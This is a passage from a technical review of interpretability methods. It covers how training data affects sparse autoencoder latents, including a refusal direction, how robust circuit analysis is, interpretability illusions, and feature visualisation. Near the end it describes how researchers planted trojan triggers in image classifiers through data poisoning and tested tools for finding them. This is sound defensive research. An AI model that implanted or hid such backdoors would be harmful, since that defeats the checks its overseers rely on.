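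The chat autoencoder's latents were also easier to interpret. Two of its top three were active at the end of harmful requests, and the third at the end of harmless ones. Of the web-text autoencoder's top three, one was often active at the end of the assistant's reply, and another on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The web-text latent closest to the refusal direction seemed to respond to harmful subjects in general, activating on words such as "bomb". Kissane and colleagues suggest that web text contains plenty of writing about harm but few harmful instructions, so a latent for such instructions would rarely be useful.

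Variance explained is an average over tokens, so it may fall only slightly when an autoencoder loses a rare concept. Suppose the activations have a total variance of 100, and a concept adds a component with a squared length of 50 on one token in 1,000. The concept contributes about 0.05 to the variance, so losing it lowers the variance explained by only about 0.05 percentage points.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap in artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tested explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features.

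Kissane and colleagues also trained autoencoders on the base model, the version of Qwen before its chat training. An autoencoder trained on the base model's activations on chats reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on web text, so in this case the choice of text mattered more than the version of the model.

Better text doesn't always solve the problem, though. Google DeepMind had trained Gemma Scope's autoencoders for chat models on pretraining text laid out as user prompts. In a 2025 progress update, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe training new autoencoders on chats and continuing to train the old ones on chats. Both made it easier to detect harmful requests from a few latents, but on unfamiliar data they closed only about half the gap to an ordinary linear probe. Adding the probe's prompts to the training text made no significant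 difference. The model may not represent harmful intent as one concept, or it may do so in a way that autoencoders learn poorly.

### Separating data from chance

Kissane and colleagues trained only one autoencoder for each combination of model and text, so chance could account for some of the differences they found. An autoencoder starts from random weights set by a number called the seed, and training with different seeds can produce different dictionaries.

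Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other, once by comparing encoders and once by comparing decoders. A latent counted as shared if both comparisons gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, the two runs shared only 30% of them. On the much smaller Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 latents, they shared 42%.

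Rarely active latents were the least likely to be shared. This fits the earlier calculation, since another latent can easily replace one that saves little. But some unshared latents were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 when tested on other text. Its partner in the other run responded to something unrelated. A single run can therefore miss a concept even if the training text contains it.

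The overlap was higher for autoencoders that had smaller dictionaries, trained for longer, or used a sparsity penalty instead of TopK, so the 30% figure doesn't apply to sparse autoencoders in general. Adding runs only slowly reduced the share of latents without a counterpart. With nine runs on Pythia 160M, about 35% of the latents in one run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* compared the effects of chance and training data by varying each separately, using sparse autoencoders with 12,288 latents on GPT-2 small. One of the four datasets, TinyStories, consists of simple stories written by language models, while the others contain more varied text.

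| What differed between the two runs | Latents that matched |
|---|---|
| Seed only (both on TinyStories) | 56% |
| Seed only (both on OpenWebText) | 55% |
| The Pile or RedPajama | 29% |
| OpenWebText or RedPajama | 24% |
| OpenWebText or TinyStories | 15% |
| The Pile or TinyStories | 11% |
| RedPajama or TinyStories | 6% |

Changing the text reduced the overlap much more than changing the seed, even when both text collections were broad. The percentages are probably too high, because the study let several latents match the same partner. The study also covers just one small model and two seeds. But the overlaps rank as one would expect if the data had an effect of its own, and the lowest all involve the most unusual collection.

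Two dictionaries can contain the same information even when their overlap is low. Suppose one run learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔) and (⅔, −⅓, ⅔). Both sets span the same three-dimensional space. But the highest cosine similarity between directions from different sets is ⅔, so the runs share no directions under the 0.7 rule.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence that this happens in practice. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 with different seeds and calculated how often each latent reappeared. The average was about 75%, but most latents reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones tended to lie in a lower-dimensional subspace that was similar from run to run, even though the individual directions changed.

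Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing unstable latents also damaged the reconstruction less, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for the difference in frequency. Many unstable latents responded to spellings or punctuation. These findings by Gerasimov and colleagues give some reason to worry less about most unstable latents. But the measurements are averages over ordinary text, so they provide little evidence about a latent that matters in one unusual situation.

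### Training on the model's own text

Cho and colleagues suspected that some of the instability comes from text the network handles badly. Their FaithfulSAE method avoids such text by training the autoencoder on text the network generates. To test the method, they trained pairs of autoencoders with different seeds and measured the share of latents each pair had in common, again with a cut-off of 0.7 but comparing only the decoders.

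Two autoencoders generally shared more of their latents when trained on the network's own text than when trained on instruction data, which consists of tasks and answers, but the size of the advantage varied. On Pythia 2.8B, they shared 29.1% with the model's own text, compared with 22.3% and 12.8% with the instruction sets Alpaca and FLAN. On Pythia 1.4B, the model's own text gave 71.5% and Alpaca 71.4%, which is no real difference with only two seeds. FLAN was again lower, at 61.1%.

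The model's own text had no such advantage over web text. For all five models, from the GPT-2, LLaMA and Gemma families, the share was lower with the model's own text than with The Pile. It was also lower than with FineWeb, another web collection, for every model except GPT-2. Cho and colleagues think web text is varied enough to cover what these models can represent, while the text the models generate may be too narrow.

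They also counted "fake features", meaning latents that were active on more than 10% of random token sequences. A latent that responds to that many random sequences probably doesn't represent a specific concept. Five of the seven models had fewer fake features when the autoencoder was trained on the model's own text than when it was trained on web text. The exceptions were the two Pythia models, whose training data was The Pile itself.

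Neither measure shows whether the dictionary is complete. Two runs could share all their latents and both lack one for harmful requests because the training text contained no such requests. A latent that correctly detects nonsense would also count as fake. The results support avoiding narrow instruction data if a broad collection is available, but they do not support replacing web text with generated text as a general rule.

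### Adding more text from the same source

Researchers usually train autoencoders on hundreds of millions of tokens or more. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) asked how much of that data is necessary. They trained autoencoders on the activations of 5, 25 and 50 million randomly sampled tokens and compared them with ones trained on 500 million. The text came from FineWeb, and the models were Gemma 2 2B, Pythia 160M and Qwen 3 8B.

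Sparse autoencoders often reconstructed activations almost as well after 5 million training tokens as after 500 million, but their individual latents took much longer to match those of the 500-million-token version. Under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, a latent matches if its encoder and decoder both pair with the same latent in the other autoencoder, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. For a TopK variant trained on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that matched was 2.2% at 5 million tokens, 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million. For an autoencoder with the usual sparsity penalty, the share rose from 28.4% at 5 million tokens to 47.3% at 50 million.

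Requiring only that a latent have the same partner in both comparisons gave much higher figures, 66.6% at 5 million tokens and 83.5% at 50 million for the TopK variant. But partners could respond to different things. In one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the latent from the small run responded to medical words, while its partner in the large run responded to mathematical expressions and code.

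The strict matches are harder to interpret because the runs may have shared a random seed. Two of the three example pairs in the paper have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from unrelated random weights. If the runs did share a seed, autoencoders with different seeds could match less well. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that a dictionary trained on part of the data and one trained on all of it will eventually agree, but only if there is a single best dictionary and training finds it. The differences between seeds suggest that real autoencoders often don't meet these conditions.

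The choice of examples mattered as well as their number. Instead of sampling at random, the researchers repeatedly picked the activation furthest from those they had already chosen, which gave unusual activations more weight. Automatic descriptions then fitted the latents better in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction was worse because the autoencoder was trained on fewer common activations. A researcher who wants latents for rare concepts may accept worse reconstruction, though the researchers didn't test whether the method finds such latents.

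Based on these results, a modest amount of training data seems to be enough if only reconstruction matters, but claims about individual latents seem to need more. The results aren't evidence that training on more FineWeb would produce a latent for something FineWeb hardly contains.

### Finding the right latent in another domain

Researchers can also miss a useful latent in a dictionary because they searched with too narrow a dataset. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied "answerability", whether a question can be answered from the information given. In Gemma Scope's autoencoders for the chat version of Gemma 2, they searched for single latents that separated answerable from unanswerable questions in SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages.

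The best latents had an accuracy of about 0.8 on SQuAD, compared with 0.9 for a linear probe. The researchers then tested the same latents and probe on four other datasets. Both did well on equations, where a question is unanswerable if a variable has no value. A few latents matched the probe on a second set of passages and questions. The latents did badly on yes-or-no questions. Some latents did well on questions about the ages of people who might or might not be famous, while the probe did badly.

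So neither method was reliably better on new data, and a latent's accuracy on SQuAD predicted its accuracy elsewhere poorly. When the researchers searched again with the other datasets, they found good latents for the yes-or-no questions, the equations and the celebrities, but these were different from the latents they had found with SQuAD. Combining several of the SQuAD latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but didn't beat the best single latent on new data.

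Unlike with the missing refusal latent, training the autoencoder on other text wouldn't have helped here, because it already had the latent. Heindrich and colleagues needed to use more than one kind of question when they chose the latents. It is also possible that the model has no general feature for answerability, only separate ones for missing variables, unknown people and so on. Their results come from one model, and they found no latents for answerability in the Llama 3 autoencoders they tried.

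### Evidence that dictionaries transfer

Other studies have found that a dictionary can work well on data unlike its training data. *Scaling Monosemanticity* trained its autoencoders only on text, yet the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge also activated on pictures of the bridge. If the network represents a concept the same way in two kinds of input, the autoencoder needs training on only one of them.

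In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested how well autoencoders transfer from base models to chat models, on a larger scale than Kissane and colleagues. They trained autoencoders with 65,536 latents on six base models, using 2 billion tokens of web text, and applied them to the chat versions. Moving from web text to chats raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and moving from the base model to the chat model added another 2% to 3%. Compared with autoencoders trained on the chat models, the loss was about 9%. This loss was much smaller for the Qwen 2.5 models, perhaps because the base versions had already learned from many conversations.

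They explain this with "feature drift", meaning that chat training mostly changes when existing features are active and creates few new ones. Their evidence comes from tokens where the base and chat models' activations clearly differed. The base autoencoder still reconstructed the chat model's activations fairly well, but with largely different latents from those it used for the base model.

This is good evidence that an autoencoder doesn't have to be retrained for every new use. But the losses are averages, and the autoencoder again reconstructed the refusal direction less well. On Gemma 2 2B, the best combination of 64 latents had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 to the true direction, which leaves 74% of its squared length unexplained. Other tests in the paper suggest that this partial version still captured much of what the model uses to refuse. Galichin and colleagues didn't report how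 well an autoencoder trained on chats reconstructs the same direction, so it isn't clear how much of the error comes from training on web text.

The results for images are also mixed. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the ImageNet photographs for three image models. They trained one linear classifier on each model's activations and another on the autoencoder's latents, and tested both on other kinds of images. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the latents added or lost.

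| Test images | DINOv2 | CLIP | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs | +0.5 | +2.4 | −2.2 |
| Sketches | +1.2 | +0.3 | −3.4 |
| Photographs chosen to be difficult | +3.6 | −2.5 | −2.4 |
| Paintings, cartoons and other art | −8.8 | −1.8 | −4.1 |

The latents helped in only five of the twelve cases, and the largest change was a loss. Olson and colleagues emphasise the gains, and it is impressive that a dictionary learned from photographs helped with sketches. ResNet did worse throughout, possibly because it was trained only on ImageNet and its activations were already less general. These tests also measure whether the latents together contain enough information to classify an image, so a single latent could change its meaning between photographs and cartoons without affecting accuracy much.

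Whether a dictionary transfers to a new domain therefore seems to depend on the network as well as the text. It has a good chance of working if the network reuses its old features there. It is more likely to fail on a concept that was rare in the training text and has its own direction.

### Checking a dictionary before using it

The easiest check is to measure reconstruction separately for each kind of input. Suppose an autoencoder explains 80% of the variance on a mixture of 95% web text and 5% chats. If the two kinds have equal variance, it could be explaining 81% on web text and only 61% on chats. A low figure for one domain is a clear warning, but a high figure is weaker evidence because a rare concept within the domain may contribute almost nothing to its variance.

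The concepts that matter to the study are therefore worth testing for directly. A researcher can collect inputs with and without each concept, train a linear probe on the network's activations, and count how many latents are needed to match the probe's performance. The inputs used to choose the latents and those used to test them should both come from several sources. A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a latent that matches a concept by chance, so *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* subtracts the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. Researchers can also train a probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions to check for lost information. Smith and colleagues found that such a probe was significantly worse on unfamiliar data than one trained on the original activations, so the autoencoder had discarded something relevant.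 These tests cannot reveal that a concept is missing if nobody thought to test for it.

Claims about a particular latent need several seeds. If the latent reappears in all three further runs, the researcher can be 95% confident that it would reappear in at least 37% of runs. With nine further runs, the figure is 72%. (These figures are the values of p for which pⁿ = 0.05, where n is the number of further runs.) *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps the text, its order and all other settings the same so that only the seed differs, and saves each autoencoder at six points between 50 million and 1 billion tokens. Comparing those versions can show whether the latent is still changing when training stops.

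Repeating the runs on a second text collection separates the effect of the text from that of the seed, provided that the two autoencoders in each pair compared have different seeds. If pairs trained on the same text share 55% of their latents and pairs trained on different texts share 25%, the difference in text accounts for the 30-point gap. A latent that reappears only in runs on chats may still represent something real in the network, but a researcher using only web text would probably never find it.

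## Testing circuits found on a narrow set of prompts

Circuit analysis can give stronger evidence than probes or sparse autoencoders about how a network works, because researchers change parts of the network and measure the effect. But the result depends on the prompts and on the values researchers substitute, so a circuit found on one set of prompts may not explain what the network does on others.

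### How researchers find a circuit

The best-studied circuit is in GPT-2 small. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the park, John threw a ball to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) explains how the model does this with a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. The proposed algorithm finds the names, discards the one that appears twice and outputs the other. Some heads detect that "John" is repeated, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

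A search for such a circuit has four steps.

1. Write prompts for the task. This study used 15 sentence templates, with the names in either of two orders. In ABBA prompts the answer comes first, as with Mary above. In BABA prompts the repeated name comes first.
2. Choose a measure. Here it is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. This lead averages about 3.5, which makes the right name about 33 times as likely (e^3.5).
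3. Choose reference inputs, whose activations will serve as replacements. This study filled the same templates with three different names, so that no name repeats.
4. Use activation patching on one component at a time and keep the components that change the lead. A component can be a whole head or a single connection between two parts, called an edge.

Researchers test the finished circuit by replacing everything outside it and dividing the remaining lead by the full model's lead. This ratio is the circuit's faithfulness score. The original score was 87%.

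### How reference inputs affect the result

Suppose a head's activation is 4 if the repeated name comes second, −4 if it comes first and 0 if no name repeats. On the prompt about Mary and John, the model's lead is 1 plus half the head's activation. The activation is 4, so the lead is 3. The table shows what happens when a researcher replaces the activation with its value on three reference inputs.

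| Reference input | Head's activation | Lead after replacement | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same order, two other names | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Three different names | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Mary and John swapped in the first clause | −4 | −1 | 4 |

For the same network and prompt, the measured effect ranges from nothing to more than the whole lead depending on the reference input, because a replacement removes only the information that differs between the prompt and the reference input.

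Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) show in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the choice of what replaces an edge's activation can change which circuit counts as correct. They studied a tiny transformer built by hand to calculate what share of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input, so replacing its activation with one from another input changes nothing. Setting the activation to zero, however, breaks the calculation. An earlier study had searched for circuits using activations from other inputs, but scored the results against the circuit that is correct when activations are set to zero. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement for searching and scoring, all three search methods they tested recovered the circuit perfectly.

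They also retested the GPT-2 circuit. Replacing edges instead of whole heads raised its faithfulness score substantially, and some combinations of choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The score rose steadily as they averaged over more reference prompts, and was higher for BABA prompts than ABBA prompts.

The score also depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Suppose the model's leads on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The ratio of the averages is 98%, but the average of the ratios is 538%. Miller and colleagues found single prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent and worried that the circuit worked only on average. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) give a more reassuring explanation in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. The extreme scores mostly come from prompts where the model barely shows the behaviour, so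 a small difference between circuit and model becomes a huge percentage.

### When the prompts change

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the GPT-2 circuit on prompts that its algorithm shouldn't be able to solve. They added a sentence such as "Mary was happy" before John's second appearance. Both names then occur twice, so discarding repeated names leaves no answer. In a second variant, Mary appears three times.

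| Prompts | Model's lead | Circuit's lead | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| Both names twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| Mary three times, John twice | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The model did worse on the new prompts, but the circuit did about as well as before because of how it was tested. On the original prompts, only the second "John" mattered to the heads that detect repetition, so the circuit includes no paths from other words to those heads. The test replaces all the paths outside the circuit with averages, which hides the second "Mary" from those heads. The circuit therefore always suppresses John, while the full model has to handle two repeated names.

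Nainani and colleagues then searched for circuits on the new prompts. The circuits they found contained the same 26 heads and all 110 original edges, plus 10 more edges for the first variant and 20 for the second. Their faithfulness scores were 77% and 78%. The original heads were therefore more general than one would expect from the narrow prompts, but the original list of edges was incomplete.

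Heads can also stay the same while the information they receive changes. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt, using a method that needs no reference inputs. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, one for ABBA and one for BABA, and the wording made little difference. In Pythia 160M, they fell into more groups, which followed the wording. The same name mover head appears in both GPT-2 groups but receives very different signals. For BABA prompts, the signal seems to mark the second item in a pair. For ABBA prompts, where the answer comes first, it seems to rely on more general cues about sentence structure. (A language model wrote these descriptions, partly from top-activating examples, so they are only suggestive.)

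Wu, Tonin and Cevher found even larger differences when they looked for circuits on 1,000 individual prompts where GPT-2 small had to make a verb agree with its subject. The prompt templates formed two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. One circuit, chosen because it encouraged plural verbs on one prompt, encouraged singular verbs on another.

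Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unlimited. This is a fair warning about claims to have found "the" circuit for a task, but the templates could still share a limited number of circuits. In GPT-2 small, Franco and colleagues combined 15 wordings with two name orders and found only two main groups.

### How much of the variation is chance

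Some differences between circuits would appear even if the templates stayed the same. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with replacement, and repeated the circuit search on each, using GPT-2 small and two small Llama models. The circuits' edges had an average overlap (intersection over union) of 0.561. At that overlap, two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72.

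Paraphrasing the prompts gave a higher average overlap, 0.799, but the two averages cover different tasks. Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the prompts for subject-verb agreement, the task on which Wu and colleagues found almost no overlap between groups of templates. The higher overlap therefore may not mean that wording matters little.

Part of the instability comes from the network, because an edge matters more on some prompts than on others. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With a small sample, the choice between similar edges therefore depends largely on which prompts happen to be included. Suppose two edges have average effects of 1.00 and 0.98, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the circuit can include only one. If their effects vary independently, the weaker edge will have the higher sample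 average about 39% of the time with 100 prompts and 0.2% of the time with 10,000.

More data seems to help. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports that circuits in the image model CLIP became steadily more stable as the number of inputs grew. *Certified Circuits* (2026) repeats the search on random subsets of the dataset and keeps only the components that appear often enough. This gave very similar circuits across 40 random seeds. Neither method can reveal a mechanism that works only on templates missing from the data.

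Unstable edges don't always matter in practice. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits to calculate directions that reduce unwanted behaviour when added to a model's activations. Circuits found from two different samples of sycophancy examples had an overlap of only 0.58, but the resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.97. Researchers who only want to change the behaviour may not need the exact edges, but they do need them to explain how the model computes its answer.

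### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

A circuit with the rest of the network held at average values is a simplified model, and it can match the original on familiar inputs but not on others. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this with other kinds of simplification in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained transformers on tasks such as matching nested brackets, then simplified the models' internal representations by keeping only their main directions or by grouping similar activations. The simplified versions matched the originals closely on inputs like the training data, but less so on new kinds of input, such as more deeply nested brackets. In some cases the simplified version failed on inputs that the original still handled correctly.

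Researchers usually choose the main directions by how much activations vary along them, which helps explain this. Suppose activations range from −5 to 5 along one direction and from −0.1 to 0.1 along another. If the two distributions have the same shape, the second direction has only 0.04% as much variance as the first, so dropping it seems harmless. But if a new kind of input produces a value of 5 along the second direction, the simplified model discards information that the original may depend on.

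### Interventions that create unnatural states

Data with too few kinds of input can mislead researchers, and so can an intervention that puts the network into a state no real input would produce. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, argue that such an intervention can make a direction seem to carry information that the network never reads from it. They call this an interpretability illusion, though it differs from the one in BERT, which came from the choice of sentences.

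Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x to its output. It has three units with activations (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second activation plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output and the second is always 0, so only the third carries the number to the output.

Suppose a researcher patches from input 5 into input 1, but only along the direction that mixes the first two units equally. This changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces the same output as input 5, but it uses the first unit, which the output ignores, to switch on the second, which real inputs never activate.

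Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. They trained a direction in a block of neurons in layer 8 so that patching along it would reverse the model's information about the order of the names. The patch reduced the model's lead by 46.7% on average, but by only 13.5% after they removed the part of the direction that later layers can't read. Replacing the whole block's activations increased the lead by 8%. They also found an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. By contrast, patching along a direction in the residual stream reduced the lead by 141%, and still reduced it by 128% after they removed the part that the name mover heads can't read.

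Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that representations naturally vary along some directions that later layers ignore, so a method that discovers this describes the network correctly. They also show that the test can reject a good direction. In the small network, the third unit's direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing the part that the output ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this shortened direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

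That figure depends on leaving the direction shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1 makes the output 5, but the suspicious mixed direction also gives 5. Either way, the test can't identify the bad direction in this network. An unnatural state isn't enough to show that a patch is bad either, because patching the third unit alone produces (1, 0, 5), a state that no real input produces.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues also question the evidence from real models. The patch in GPT-2's neurons changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. A percentage reduction in the lead can also exaggerate a tiny change. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, and the wrong name has all the remaining probability, the lead falls by about half. In a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested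 each direction on the same pair of facts, so it may not work for any others. On GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues respond that several components usually share a task, so a component still matters if patching it removes half of the lead.

The two sides disagree less about GPT-2 than the word "illusion" suggests. Wu, Geiger and colleagues repeated the experiment and could change the answer in about 70% of cases by patching the residual stream, but in only 4% by patching the neurons. So neither side has good evidence that the neurons normally carry the order of the names. A successful patch shows that a researcher can control the output from a given place, but it takes further evidence, such as the effect of replacing the whole component, to show that the network itself uses that place.

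### Testing a circuit on held-out templates

A useful test uses templates that weren't used to find the circuit. With 15 templates, a researcher could search for the circuit on ten and test it on the other five. Splitting the prompts at random would put every template in both sets and test little more than new names. The held-out set should also include changes in structure, such as a different name order or a second repeated name, because a new verb doesn't test the proposed algorithm. The researcher should write down what the algorithm predicts for each template before running the test, and can then construct inputs for cases that the templates miss.

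The researcher should keep the circuit, measure and reference inputs fixed during the test, and report the model's lead, the circuit's lead and their ratio for each template. A circuit that outperforms the model has also failed to explain it, as happened on the prompts with two repeated names. Repeating the test with a second type of reference input shows whether the result depends on which type is used.

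If the circuit fails on a template, the researcher can search for a new circuit on that template to help locate the problem. Repeating the original search on fresh samples of the original templates gives a baseline for the overlap between the old and new circuits. Suppose those repeats have an overlap of 0.56. An overlap of 0.05 with the new circuit would then be evidence of a different mechanism, while 0.55 would not. If the heads match but the edges don't, the researcher can still claim that the model reuses those heads, but should claim the full circuit only for the templates on which it passed.

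Makelov and colleagues tested their GPT-2 direction on new names, objects and templates, and it still worked, so held-out templates don't protect against the problem they describe. To support a claim about a direction, a researcher should therefore also patch the whole component, make a comparison with random weights, and check whether the patched activations stay within the range that real prompts produce. If they fall outside that range, the patch alone can't show what the network does on ordinary inputs, though the claim may still be correct.

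## Testing with inputs that no dataset contains

The methods described so far all use inputs that somebody collected or wrote from a template. More data from a source won't show how a network responds to kinds of input that the source never supplies. Researchers can instead optimise an input until it strongly activates a unit, have a generative model produce the text or images they specify, or work out a unit's effect from the network's weights.

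### Optimising an input

For an image network, researchers usually start from random noise. They calculate how a unit's activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, adjust all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeat. They call this activation maximisation or feature visualisation. In the notation of *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), the goal is to find the input x with the highest value of

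L(x) − λR(x)

Here L is the quantity to raise, such as the unit's activation. R is the regulariser, a penalty for images that look unnatural, and λ sets the penalty's weight.

Optimising an image without a penalty often produces fine-grained noise, as *Probing the Probes* (2025) notes. This noise resembles the patterns in adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network. *SALVE* (2025) therefore penalises large pixel values and total variation, which measures the differences between neighbouring pixels. It also transforms the image at random at each step, so a pattern that depends on exact pixel positions gains little.

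Suppose a noisy image gives a unit an activation of 12 and has a total variation of 40, while a striped image gives 10 and has a total variation of 8. Without a penalty, the noisy image scores higher. If we subtract λ = 0.1 times the total variation, the noise scores 12 − 4 = 8 and the stripes score 10 − 0.8 = 9.2, so the researcher sees stripes. This helps if the noise is an artefact, but if the unit really detects a fine, grainy texture, the penalty hides it. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that hand-designed regularisers may introduce biases. Optimisation removes the dependence on a particular dataset, but the result still depends on the researcher's idea of a natural image.

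Optimised images can suggest concepts that the top-activating examples leave out. *NeuroInspect* (Ju, Park and Lee, 2023) describes a neuron whose top-activating ImageNet photographs gave no hint of a connection to spiders. Images optimised to raise both the neuron's activation and the network's score for a chosen class suggested the connection. Since this objective rewards anything that looks like the chosen class, a spider in the image is weak evidence by itself that the neuron responds to spiders. The evidence would be stronger if the image activated the neuron much more than one optimised for the spider class alone.

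Text is harder to optimise because a word can't become slightly more like another word. One method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, uses gradients to find tokens worth swapping, but *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for this task, notes that it doesn't keep the text fluent. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) extends the method to raise activation and fluency together. The extended method returns prompts ranging from natural ones with moderate activations to stranger ones with high activations. Researchers can see what activates a unit in text only slightly different from ordinary writing, which a model is more likely to encounter in use than gibberish.

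### Searching for implanted triggers

It is hard to know whether an optimised image has revealed something true about a network, because nobody has a list of right answers. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) solved this in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* by giving an image classifier 12 known trojans, which are hidden behaviours that make a network give a particular wrong answer when its input contains a trigger. They changed a small share of the images or labels in the network's training data, then trained it for two more passes through the data.

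| Type of trigger | Example | Share of training images changed | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the image | Smiley face makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 1 in 3,000 | 92–98% |
| Style of the whole image | Elephant-skin texture makes it answer "ice cream" | 1 in 3,000 | 82–100% |
| Object in the scene | Fork makes it answer "cicada" | About 1 in 1,500 | 31–43% |

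There were four triggers of each type. The network's accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so a normal test would have given little sign of the triggers.

Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution tools, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the network's output. These tools need an input image, so the researchers used images that already contained a patch trigger and measured how well each tool's map correlated with the patch's position in 100 of them. Their baseline was an edge detector, which ignores the network. Only occlusion, which covers parts of an image and records how the output changes, consistently beat the baseline. Five other tools did modestly better than it on average. Most of the tools therefore did poorly even on images containing the trigger, and an investigator wouldn't have such images in practice.

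The researchers then tested nine synthesis methods, seven from earlier work and two new ones, without giving them any images that contained the triggers. Each method produced 100 images per trigger, and the researchers kept the ten that best met its objective. They recruited 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the images from one method, and the tenth saw images from all nine. For each trigger, participants chose from eight answers, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

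With the best method, people chose the right answer 49% of the time. If everyone who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random, about 42% of answers came from recognising it (0.42 + 0.58/8 = 0.49). No method worked for the style triggers. The group that saw every method's images did best overall, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Optimising images for the output unit of the affected class worked better than optimising them for the ten inner units that most influenced that output. Casper and colleagues suggest that networks recognise a trigger through a pattern across many units, and that looking at single units produces distracting features unrelated to the trigger.

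They conclude that synthesis tools "do more with less" than attribution tools. The scores can't be compared directly, because one test measured correlations between maps and the other measured people's choices. But synthesis, unlike attribution, can at least begin without an example of the failure.

Casper and colleagues also list several limits. Twelve triggers of three types don't represent every kind of flaw, and multiple-choice results may depend on the survey's design. Networks tend to learn trojans strongly, so natural flaws may be harder to find. The researchers therefore don't treat a poor score as strong evidence that a tool is useless. The task was also easier than a real search, since the researchers knew which of the 1,000 classes to investigate and participants chose from options that included the right answer.

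*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to beat the 49% record and to identify four more object triggers that the organisers had kept secret. Yun's team set a new record by training an image generator to produce patches that fooled the network. Of the five entries, two identified all four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), two identified three, and one identified only the spoon. Across the original study and the competition, at least one method worked for each patch trigger and each object trigger, but the style triggers remained unsolved.

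Both entries that found all four secret triggers compared the altered network with a clean one. Nicolson's method, for example, calculated how sensitive each network was to a long list of concepts and looked for the largest differences. This strategy requires a clean version, which somebody checking a newly released model for unknown flaws usually won't have. Another entrant found that optimising directly for a class tended to show its ordinary features and obscure the trigger. Those features are harder to rule out without a clean network for comparison.

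### Writing and drawing test cases

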